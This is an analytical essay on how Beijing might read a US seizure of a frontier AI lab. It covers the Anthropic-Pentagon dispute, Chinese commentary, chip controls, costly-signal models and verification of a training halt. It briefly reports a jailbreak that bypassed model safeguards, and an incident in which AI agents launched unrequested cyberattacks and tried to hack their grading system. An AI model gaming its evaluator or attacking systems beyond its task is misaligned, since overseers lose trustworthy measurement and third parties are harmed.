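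Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that all the court's judges would probably rehear the case. The Pentagon did not wait for the courts before moving away from Anthropic. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was speeding up the switch and had begun to deploy other frontier models tuned for military use.

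杨 reported that in early September the commerce secretary said Anthropic had resolved its differences with the government, while the Pentagon kept the company on its list of risks.

### The Fable 5 ban and the work for the NSA

The Commerce Department had its own dispute with Anthropic. On 12 June the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer.

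The letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the concern to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor software flaws, all already known. The company said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly brought the problem to the government.

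The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that Anthropic had meanwhile worked with regulators on a new classifier that screens for attempts to exploit software flaws.

For 18 days the government had controlled who could use a model, which is one of the main powers a seizure would give it. It did this without taking over the weights, the computers or the staff, and it needed no new law.

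Press reports about the NSA's use of Mythos against Chinese networks appeared in the same month. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then in court defending its decision to keep Claude out of its systems. If the reports are right, one part of the department treated Anthropic as a risk while another relied on it for work against China. The details need caution because the work is secret and the Cairo Review repeats press reports. Chinese intelligence may know more than the newspapers did. The NSA's work probably mattered more to Beijing than the contract dispute, because Chinese networks were the target.

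### What Chinese commentators said

China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the August ruling without comment, while Beijing Review, an official magazine, published a critical essay by Wang Jiahao of the Shanghai Institute of American Studies. In *AI Crossroads*, Wang (2026) sees the case as a sign of "technological hegemony", in which the American state ties private innovation to its own power and may turn advanced technology into a means of coercion. Wang accuses Washington of a double standard for restricting foreign companies on security grounds while pushing ahead with military AI. Wang calls for shared international rules and does not suggest that China should build faster.

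The Paper, a state-affiliated news outlet, presented the dispute as Silicon Valley against Washington. It noted that more than 550 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

Yao and Li, both at Fudan University in Shanghai, published their account on 28 February, a day after the deadline. They described the threat to use the Defense Production Act and treated the dispute as a struggle over who defines AI safety. So Chinese specialists knew within a day of the deadline that Washington had considered requisitioning a model. Another researcher, Gao Lingyun, called national security "a political tool aimed at making enterprises serve its own interests".

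The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, which surveys official, semi-official and social media, finds that many commentators concluded that a company can choose whether to work for the military but can't dictate how the military uses what it buys. Some thought Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself by presenting AI as a matter of national security, which strengthened the government's claim to control it. Amodei had once compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

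ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports a common view that China settled years ago whether AI companies can limit military use, because its own companies never pretended they could. It also cites two Chinese responses to the dispute. TMTPost, a business and technology outlet, wrote that idealists who try to balance commerce and ethics would end up under "the wheels of power", and predicted a longer fight between Washington and Silicon Valley. Weijin Research, an independent analysis firm, asked whether any technology company was safe in such a political climate.

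On Chinese social media, the main response was irony. Anthropic had cut off Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025 and lobbied for tighter limits on chip sales to China, and now it had a label previously used for Huawei. In the week of the ultimatum, it had also accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Many Chinese readers thought the accusation was hypocritical because Anthropic had trained its own models on other people's writing. The mockery is probably better evidence of Anthropic's reputation in China than of how Chinese people understand American strategy.

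ChinaTalk also quotes a forum user who asked whether DeepSeek's founder would dare tell the Chinese army what it could use his model for. The forum is Taiwanese, so the question is not evidence of opinion in mainland China.

A column called Xinzhi Observatory, on the Chinese news site Guancha, took a less common view. It argued that Amodei's position comes from fear of highly capable AI in anyone's hands, not from hostility to a particular country. Anthropic "draws red lines in both directions," the columnist wrote. On this reading, the same fear explains Anthropic's complaints about Chinese labs and its refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI.

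The columnist was only partly right. Anthropic refused its own government and suffered serious harm for it, which is hard to explain if it only wanted to help the United States win. But Amodei has also argued that democracies should keep an advantage over authoritarian rivals in AI, so he is worried about both the technology and who controls it. In a future seizure, a Chinese official who accepted the column's argument might believe Anthropic's leaders if they said a model was too dangerous to run, and might be more willing to see the government takeover as a halt if those leaders publicly supported it.

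### Was the question really settled?

The claim that the state always overrides company ethics is overstated, because the government had shown that it could punish a lab for refusing but not that it could make one obey. By December Anthropic had lost military business to competitors with fewer objections. But it had not accepted the Pentagon's clause, had won in one court, and still had its models and its private owners.

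There are also reasons to doubt that China has fully settled the matter. In February 2025 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, printed an article in which Professor Zhu Qichao asked who should be responsible when an autonomous weapon makes a bad decision. ChinaTalk takes its publication there as a sign that the leadership considers the subject open to debate. The Cairo Review says there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in military work. If that is correct, the question may look settled partly because no Chinese lab has had a public dispute with the army.

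Rosen reports that Chinese state-affiliated commentary also treated the dispute as proof that the American system was unstable and that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian and military technology, gave it an advantage. This is hard to reconcile with the belief that the American state always gets its way. A seizure would be mostly a formality if Washington already controls its labs. But if officials in Washington can't agree about even one supplier, a seizure would show that they had overcome their divisions, and China would have lost an advantage that its commentators had been celebrating.

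### What published opinion reveals about the leadership

None of this commentary directly shows what Xi and his colleagues believe. The Atlantic Council treats it as evidence of how the Chinese political apparatus wants people at home to see the dispute. The party benefits from presenting the United States as chaotic and American military AI as dangerous. Many outlets may agree because of censorship as well as conviction.

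The Soviet cases suggest how far official claims could be from private views. Neither the KGB's briefings on American germ weapons nor Molotov's public attack on the Baruch Plan was a reliable guide to what senior officials thought. Researchers learned this only through interviews and archives, and they have nothing similar for Beijing in 2026.

Published opinion still has some value because it shows which arguments people can make in public. Scholars at state-linked institutes may make similar arguments in reports for officials. The most informative pieces are probably those without an obvious propaganda purpose, such as the Guancha column that took Anthropic's fears seriously and the People's Daily article that left a hard question open.

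The leadership's actions would be better evidence, but neither survey describes a change in Chinese policy in response to the dispute. The two governments did consider a dialogue on frontier AI at the presidential summit in Beijing in mid-May. The Cairo Review attributes this mainly to Mythos. A new capability may therefore have drawn more of Beijing's attention than three months of argument about who controlled Anthropic.

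### The case that a seizure would be old news

In his Cairo Review essay, the analyst Paul Triolo gives several reasons why Beijing might already think of American labs as instruments of the state. A former NSA director joined OpenAI's board. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make labs report on their models, and frontier models then moved into classified networks. Lab leaders have compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons. Americans may hear this comparison as a private opinion or a sales pitch, but a Chinese official who assumes the labs and the government work together could hear it as a statement of American intentions.

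Such an official would not learn much from a change of ownership, just as Soviet officials probably learned little from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Officials who are accustomed to the state steering companies also have less reason than most to think legal ownership matters.

This argument is convincing about Beijing's belief that American labs will do what the state needs, but a seizure could still change its other beliefs. Suppose Chinese leaders are 95 per cent sure that the labs serve the state, but see only a 10 per cent chance that Washington has started a crash programme to build superintelligence. Suppose also that, for each belief, a seizure is five times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, a seizure would raise the first figure from 95 to about 99 per cent and the second from 10 to about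 36 per cent.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an act can reveal little new on one question and still be alarming on another. Washington's control over its labs also doesn't settle whether it will race, since it could order them either to speed up or to stop. In the race game described earlier, the important factor was how likely Beijing thought American restraint was, and Beijing couldn't judge that just from knowing that Anthropic or OpenAI would follow orders.

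### What a seizure would add

A seizure would be a sign of urgency, because the government already had procurement rules, export controls and voluntary testing, which it could use faster and more cheaply than taking over a company. Triolo, who expects hard nationalization only as a last resort, lists four things that could push Washington to it: a model that crosses a dangerous threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on a lab, and a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough. A Chinese analyst who agreed with Triolo would conclude from a seizure that at least one of these had happened, but wouldn't know which.

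The analyst would probably worry most about a jump in capability. The February dispute is a good reason not to assume that one prompted the seizure, because the Pentagon was ready to requisition Claude over the wording of a contract. Personal anger can also lead to drastic measures. Before the deadline, a senior defence official told Axios that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this". If the government seized a company it was already feuding with in public, the seizure could easily be a continuation of that feud.

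The inference would be stronger if the government seized a lab it had no quarrel with. It would also be stronger if other labs were willing to do the same work, as OpenAI was in February, because the government would have passed over an easier choice. Beijing might then reasonably suspect that the seized lab had something its competitors lacked.

Military command would change how quickly the government could use a model. In February Amodei could refuse a request, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove his products. If officers ran the lab, nobody at the company could refuse, and the military could use models the public had never seen. Chinese commentators who think the state always wins may assume this is already true. But a planner preparing for a crisis over Taiwan would want to know whether the Americans needed hours or months to start using a new model. A seizure would be important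 evidence of that.

A seizure could also end commercial access, which the Fable 5 directive interrupted for only 18 days. Chinese-controlled companies officially lost access to Anthropic's products in 2025, but if Anthropic's accusations of distillation are true, some Chinese labs were still learning a great deal from Claude's answers. They could no longer do so if commercial access ended.

Beijing might also see some benefit in a seizure. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had already overtaken American ones in total downloads on the website Hugging Face by early 2026, according to Duffy. Triolo thinks the Fable 5 episode could persuade more governments and companies outside the United States to choose Chinese models, because Washington can't switch them off. A seizure would give them a much stronger reason to do so, and Chinese leaders could welcome the lab's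 former customers even if they feared the lab itself.

Rival states would also know less about the lab. The dispute in 2026 produced court opinions, company statements and public insults, all of which foreign analysts could read. Rosen calls this visibility a "significant intelligence dividend" for America's competitors. A government-run lab would have fewer public contract disputes and publish less, just when Beijing most wanted to know what the Americans were doing.

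### Two governments making the same mistake

Triolo thinks the greatest danger is that each country will mistake the other's soft nationalization for militarization. When Washington brings its labs closer to the Pentagon and the NSA, Chinese analysts see a weapons programme. When Beijing steers its companies through plans and procurement, American analysts see labs that the state has effectively nationalized. Officials in each country can then use the other's behaviour to justify more control at home, which the other country will see as further proof.

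In his view, both readings are partly true but leave out a problem the two governments share. Frontier AI is a commercial product, a scientific tool and a possible weapon at the same time, and neither government has worked out how to supervise all three uses. The June executive order, for instance, was partly an attempt to protect computer networks from new kinds of attack, and Chinese steering is partly an effort to help private companies grow.

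Triolo's description of Chinese opinion about the Pentagon dispute matches the surveys. His account of Chinese reactions to Fable 5 is a forecast, and he quotes no Chinese analyst on the engineers at the NSA. But the wording of the June directive makes his forecast plausible. The directive barred only foreigners, even though a jailbreak that made Fable 5 dangerous would have made it dangerous in American hands too. Officials may have chosen export controls because they were the quickest legal tool, but a Chinese reader would still have seen an order that divided users by nationality, which looks more like protecting a national asset than fixing a safety problem.

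Triolo worries that American labs encourage this reading when they combine warnings about dangerous AI with arguments for staying ahead of China. If safety rules always come with measures to hold China back, Beijing has little reason to treat the two as separate. He is more hopeful about a suggestion from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, that an international body modelled on the nuclear inspection agency could include China.

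Better communication would help only where the two sides misunderstand each other. If the NSA was using an Anthropic model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, Chinese analysts who saw a military purpose in that work were right, though they could still be wrong about why Washington restricted the model's sister, Fable 5. If Washington later seized a lab and promised that it was acting only for safety, Beijing would have good reason to doubt the promise and ask whether the NSA's work had stopped.

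## Chinese readings of the American slowdown debate, September to December 2026

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on American AI companies, including his own, to slow down, and asked Washington to tighten its restrictions on China. Triolo had warned that Beijing has little reason to separate safety from containment when Americans keep proposing them together. The Chinese response to the essay is the best recent evidence on whether he was right.

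### The appeal and its China measures

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, since about the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building its own successors, which could leave people unable to understand or control the results. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

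Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of development, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. Training would continue throughout. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for safety work without giving up the American lead.

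To protect America's lead in AI, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He also wanted action against distillation and the theft of model weights. He believed these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". People's Daily Online soon quoted that line to Chinese readers in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

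Amodei's reason for the pairing, besides rivalry, was that American labs would lose their lead, and perhaps their influence over how anyone builds AI, if they slowed down and Chinese labs did not. He told CBS News this was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. Anthropic had argued in May that the United States was most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if it first defended its advantage in computing power.

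The race game described earlier shows how the pairing could still backfire, by making Washington readier to slow down but Beijing less ready. Suppose chip controls make holding back alone less dangerous for Washington, because China cannot catch up as quickly, and so raise its value from 0 to 1. Washington then needs to be only 50 per cent sure of Chinese restraint, down from 67. But Beijing would have fewer chips to recover with, so holding back alone becomes more dangerous for it. If the value of doing so falls from 0 to −1, Beijing needs to be 75 per cent sure of American restraint.

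Some of Amodei's competitors agreed with him. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). The government was much less receptive. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China.

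In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the most capable models. Amodei again rejected a pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He applauded the White House's new agreements with China but still wanted coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

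### "Cold War playbook"

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, responded to the essay within a day. Its commentary, reprinted in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), calls the essay a Cold War script presented as a call to end "involution", the Chinese term for ruinous competition. By its account, Amodei wants to choke off China's technology first, widen the gap, and then negotiate a joint slowdown on American terms.

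That is a hostile but fairly accurate summary of the China measures. The commentary goes further when it calls monopoly the essay's true purpose. If Amodei had cared only about beating China, he would not have needed to invite outside evaluators into Anthropic or ask for limits on American labs.

Several experts told the newspaper that the safety argument served commercial interests. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, said on 13 September that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI at a Shenzhen institute and once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose product seems to decide the fate of civilization becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, thought it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation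 while openly trying to slow China down.

Some American critics were similarly suspicious of Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Chinese readers' distrust of Amodei is therefore not proof that they had misunderstood him.

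In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published on 16 September, Qi (2026) interviewed experts who thought that the companies calling for a slowdown and the officials opposing one both wanted to contain China. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade said both groups saw AI as the key to preserving American hegemony. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, said Americans assume that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

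The weakness of this argument is that it treats both racing and slowing down as containment, so nothing an American lab does with its own models could count as evidence of good faith. Chinese analysts who reason this way would have to look elsewhere for reassurance, most likely at whether Washington relaxed its chip controls. They might give the US government no credit for seizing a lab and stopping its work, even if doing so was a real sacrifice.

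In the same article, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua made a more testable claim: "No company will actually slow down." He expected American companies to ask others to slow down while continuing themselves. By December, Anthropic had begun to act on Amodei's promises by working with embedded evaluators, but no American lab had carried out a slowdown.

### What the ministries said

The Foreign Ministry was more careful than the newspapers. On 14 September a reporter asked its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about the calls to slow down and about Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. Guo replied that everyone should promote open and inclusive AI, and that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served nobody's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

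Guo's Chinese wording is more ambiguous than the English version suggests. *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (吴 and 曹, 2026) quotes him as objecting to "threat narratives" of all kinds. He could have meant stories about dangerous AI, stories about a dangerous China, or both, since the reporter had asked about both. Guo did not say whether China would join a slowdown, and he had good reason to leave the question open ten days before a presidential summit.

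News reports disagree about what the Commerce Ministry was responding to. According to Stan, the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, presents the ministry's complaint about an American AI monopoly as a response to an accusation made a few days before the essay, when the FBI, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. The ministry called that charge groundless and said many AI companies used the method.

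The timing alone made the essay harder to read as a safety proposal. Chinese officials were already answering an accusation from American security agencies when Amodei, the head of a company named as a victim, asked for a crackdown on the same practice. They could see the accusation and the essay as one campaign without believing that Amodei and the agencies had coordinated.

### Chinese concern about losing control

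Few of these Chinese critics said AI was safe. The Global Times commentary conceded that rapid progress had brought real dangers, including loss of control, and called them a problem for all humanity. It argued that shutting China out would make these dangers worse. Liu, despite his suspicions about valuations, said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, made nearly the opposite complaint to Guo's, that American policy paid too little attention to safety. He told Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that Washington's preoccupation with China threatened to push safety and long-term risks aside.

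ABC News reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security had also called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. This is a sign of high-level concern, but it is ambiguous because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A security minister who uses it may be thinking of foreign spies and threats to party rule as well as AI that escapes human control.

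Most of the experts the Global Times quoted were trade, telecoms or policy specialists, and the newspaper chose them, so their comments are a poor guide to what Chinese AI researchers think about the danger.

### Talking about safety, restricting chips

Diplomacy continued despite the hostile commentary. Reuters reported on 14 September that the two governments planned to discuss the risks of frontier AI later that month. He Yadong, the spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, said they held a first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The consultations also covered tariffs and investment, so Chinese negotiators would have found it natural to treat AI safety and trade restrictions as parts of one bargain.

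Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". The White House probably did so because Trump dislikes the term "AI", but a Chinese official who took the American text literally might have wondered whether Washington thought it was building superintelligence.

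Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). On 28 September Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the government dialogue, which he described as part of building a stable relationship, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The same spokesman had complained of fear-mongering two weeks earlier.

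The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China again insisted on human control in its account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such commitment in the written statements.

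A new American rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese labs had been renting such chips abroad because they could not import them. In The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), unnamed sources said that Moonshot would expect the time between its major models to double if it lost this access completely.

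In September, Amodei had asked for action on remote access. Nothing shows that his essay caused the rule, and Washington had been tightening chip controls for years. But a Chinese official comparing his requests with what had happened by December would have found that the government had restricted Chinese labs without making any American lab slow down, which made Ma's cynical forecast look fairly accurate.

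### A seizure that came with new chip controls

If Washington seized a lab, said it was acting for safety and tightened chip controls in the same week, Chinese officials would find the controls much easier to verify than a halt in training at the lab. Chinese companies would know within days which data centres had cut them off, but officials would have to rely on Washington's word that training had stopped. Soviet scientists had the same problem in 1969, when they disbelieved Nixon's halt to the American offensive biological weapons programme.

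The order of steps would also be a problem, as it was with the Baruch Plan. Under Amodei's approach, China would lose access to chips first and learn only later what it might gain from a joint slowdown. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like for Beijing if Washington was also restricting China's computing power. Amodei's answer is that a larger American lead makes a deal possible. That could persuade Washington but still leave Beijing with little reason to sign.

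The September reactions may nevertheless exaggerate how badly Beijing would respond to a seizure. Chinese commentators were answering a company executive whose own president had rejected the idea of slowing down, so they could dismiss the proposal without consequence. A government that took over a lab and gave up its revenue would be harder to dismiss. But Chinese officials might find a seizure more frightening than an essay, because Washington would then control the models. Beijing has not yet had an actual American slowdown to respond to.

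Beijing's actions are more encouraging than its newspapers' coverage. It continued the dialogue despite the essay, and the presidents still discussed AI in the month the new chip rule took effect. But talks and an incident channel require China to give up very little, and officials had planned the first discussion independently of Amodei's proposal. Their willingness to talk does not show that they would accept limits on Chinese labs while the controls remained.

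*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten trade restrictions to obtain limits on both countries. The threat can work only if Beijing believes it can avoid the restrictions by agreeing. After a seizure, Washington could offer to suspend some chip controls in return for Chinese limits that inspectors could check. That would give Beijing a reason to cooperate, but would also give up part of the lead that Amodei thinks makes a slowdown safe.

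## How a rival could tell a seizure meant for safety from one meant for speed

If Washington seized a lab, it would probably announce within hours that it was protecting the public, whatever its motive. Scholars call such statements cheap talk because a speaker with other intentions can make them just as easily. To learn the motive, Chinese officials would need a costly signal, an act that shows intent because a state with other intentions would lose too much by imitating it.

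Civilian labels are also easy to fake. The Soviet Union hid germ weapons work inside Biopreparat, an officially civilian organization. A government that seized a lab for speed could just as easily call it a safety institute and appoint a scientist to run it.

### What makes a signal costly

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can back up their words. They can sink costs by paying for something upfront, such as mobilizing troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, usually because people at home would punish them. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also creates a greater risk of war.

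A threat is easier to make believable through sunk costs than a reassurance is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies Fearon's ideas to a United States that might soon have AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. A government that planned to use such AI against its rivals would badly want to avoid an attack before it was ready, so it would accept any sunk cost that a peaceful government would accept, and then carry out its plan anyway.

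Buying out a lab's shareholders and giving up its customers would be a large sacrifice, but a government seizing the lab for speed might make the same one. A rival could therefore infer how much Washington wanted control of the lab, but very little about why.

Tying hands has a different weakness. A president could publicly promise never to train a larger model, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from doing so. A country with dominant AI might also stop caring about its reputation abroad.

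In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd explained that an act can reassure only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a simple version of his model in which two states interact twice, each time choosing simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. If both defect, each gets 0. A state that cooperates while the other defects gets −1. A benign state values mutual cooperation at 2 and cheating a cooperative partner at 1, and a hostile state swaps these two values.

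The stakes in the first round are α times those in the second. If each state gives a probability *t*, below one half, to the other's being benign, these payoffs imply that first-round cooperation fully separates benign states from hostile ones when

2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

If the size of the reassuring act, α, is below this range, a hostile state behaves well at first so that it can cheat later, when more is at stake, and if α is above the range, even a benign state is afraid to cooperate. α can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5 when trust is at 30 per cent, but must lie between 0.20 and 0.25 when trust is at 10 per cent. A reassuring act always exists in theory, but two very suspicious governments would have to choose its size very precisely.

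Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. Cooperation was most informative at intermediate stakes, as Kydd expected, but players cooperated less often than the model predicts. Even the best signals left them quite uncertain, and low initial trust did more harm than the theory allows. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, also question the assumption that the meaning of a costly signal is obvious, and find that people's beliefs can move further apart after one. Chinese officials who already distrusted Washington might therefore be the hardest to reassure.

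Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who in 1988 announced a cut of 500,000 Soviet troops without waiting for the West to do the same. A leader planning to invade Western Europe would have been very unlikely to do that. But Gorbachev also falsely denied that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. A sincere signal about one programme can be a poor guide to another, so Beijing would have good reason to examine other programmes as well as the seized lab.

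### From 30 per cent to 86

Suppose Beijing sees a 30 per cent chance that Washington seized the lab for safety and a 70 per cent chance that it did so for speed. The president then makes a speech about safety. Beijing thinks the probability of such a speech is 0.8 if the motive is safety and 0.4 if it is speed. The chance of a safety motive and a speech is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the chance of a speed motive and a speech is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. After the speech, Beijing should put the chance of a safety motive at 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 46 per cent.

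If Washington instead halts training under foreign inspection, the probability of that step might be 0.7 for a safety-minded government and 0.05 for a racing one. The same calculation then puts the probability that the seizure was meant for safety at 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.035), or about 86 per cent.

| What Washington might do | Probability if it wants safety | Probability if it is racing | Beijing's belief in a safety motive if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
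|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a safety speech | 0.8 | 0.4 | 46% | 13% |
| Halt training under foreign inspection | 0.7 | 0.05 | 86% | 12% |

A safety-minded government is 14 times as likely as a racing one to halt the training, but only twice as likely to make the speech. The last column shows that staying silent about safety would weaken a rival's belief that the seizure was meant for safety about as much as refusing to let inspectors in, because most governments that cared about safety would at least mention it. The speech is therefore worth making even though it persuades few people.

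In the race game described earlier, Beijing held back only if it was at least two-thirds sure of American restraint. If it equated a safety motive with restraint, it would keep racing after the speech but hold back after the inspected halt.

### What Chinese analysts could look for

Jervis thought the difference between defensive and offensive preparations was very important. That difference would be hard to see in a seized lab, so analysts would have to infer it from smaller signs.

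Washington would probably have to announce who commanded the lab, and Chinese analysts could study that person's career. Patell and Guest think appointing people with a record of restraint would help a little. But a civilian director might have a military deputy who made the real decisions, and soldiers guarding the lab might only be there to prevent theft. Rivals would learn more from the rules on who could approve a training run or give the model to the armed forces, if outsiders could check that officials followed them.

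A halt to large training runs would be much better evidence, but nobody outside can observe one. A lack of new products would prove little, since a state lab could keep its models to itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state could split a run among several smaller data centres, or make it hard to tell training a model from running it for users.

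Power use is easier to observe. One H100, an Nvidia AI chip, draws about as much power as an average American home, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much as a small city, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Heat and transmission lines show up in satellite images. A cold site could not be training anything, but a warm one might be training a new model, studying the dangerous one or running services for hospitals. A government could also shut down the well-known site and train somewhere else.

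Analysts could follow the lab's staff through job advertisements, conference programmes and scientific papers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted the people whom developers credited for well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. A halt would be more believable if hundreds of such people took unrelated jobs, and less believable if the lab hired hundreds more chip engineers. A racing government could move staff to a contractor and claim to have dispersed them, as General Smirnov probably said the Americans had done with their germ scientists. Staff movements will also become a weaker sign as AI takes over more of the research, because a lab could then race with few people.

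Secrecy would increase under almost any motive, but the choice of what to keep secret might reveal more about the government's aims. A government trying to warn the world would have reason to publish evidence that the model was dangerous, although a government could also publish a few harmless studies and hide the rest. Patell and Guest discuss Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's rules for its most sensitive projects. The defence secretary can exempt some of these projects from normal reporting to Congress, so that only a handful of members are told. Banning that exemption for weapons derived from AI would be a sign of restraint, but it could also alarm Beijing by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

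The budget would be partly public, because Congress would have to pay for the lab and suppliers would notice orders for chips and power equipment. Total spending could mislead, because compensating shareholders might cost far more than the research. Spending on new computing capacity would be a better guide to the seizure's purpose, but officials could put it in a classified budget or leave it to private companies. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing an organization's spending with what it claims to be doing. For example, a leading AI company that said it had spent $1 billion on weather simulations would deserve a closer look.

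Beijing could learn much from how Washington treated the other labs. If officials halted one company, saying its model was dangerous, but let its competitors build something similar, safety would be a poor explanation. Stopping every lab would be more consistent with a safety motive, though a racing government might also do that to gather all the chips and engineers in one place. Analysts would then need to find out whether the other labs' chips had gone idle or moved to the seized lab.

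Only Chinese officials would know whether they had received advance notice. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to create in September 2026 would be an obvious way to give it. But a government seizing the lab for speed could also give a private assurance, and a notice can contain very little, as Truman's vague remark to Stalin at Potsdam did. Such a government would risk more by giving notice days ahead and including test results that Chinese scientists could check and the location of the lab's computers, because Beijing could use the time and the information to respond.

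The most convincing sign that a seizure was meant for safety would be letting foreign inspectors go where they wanted. A guided tour is easy to stage, and even an honest one can fail to convince, as happened at Fort Detrick in 1972. Beijing would want inspectors who could stay on site, measure the power supply, interview staff and visit other sites at short notice.

### Checking that training has stopped

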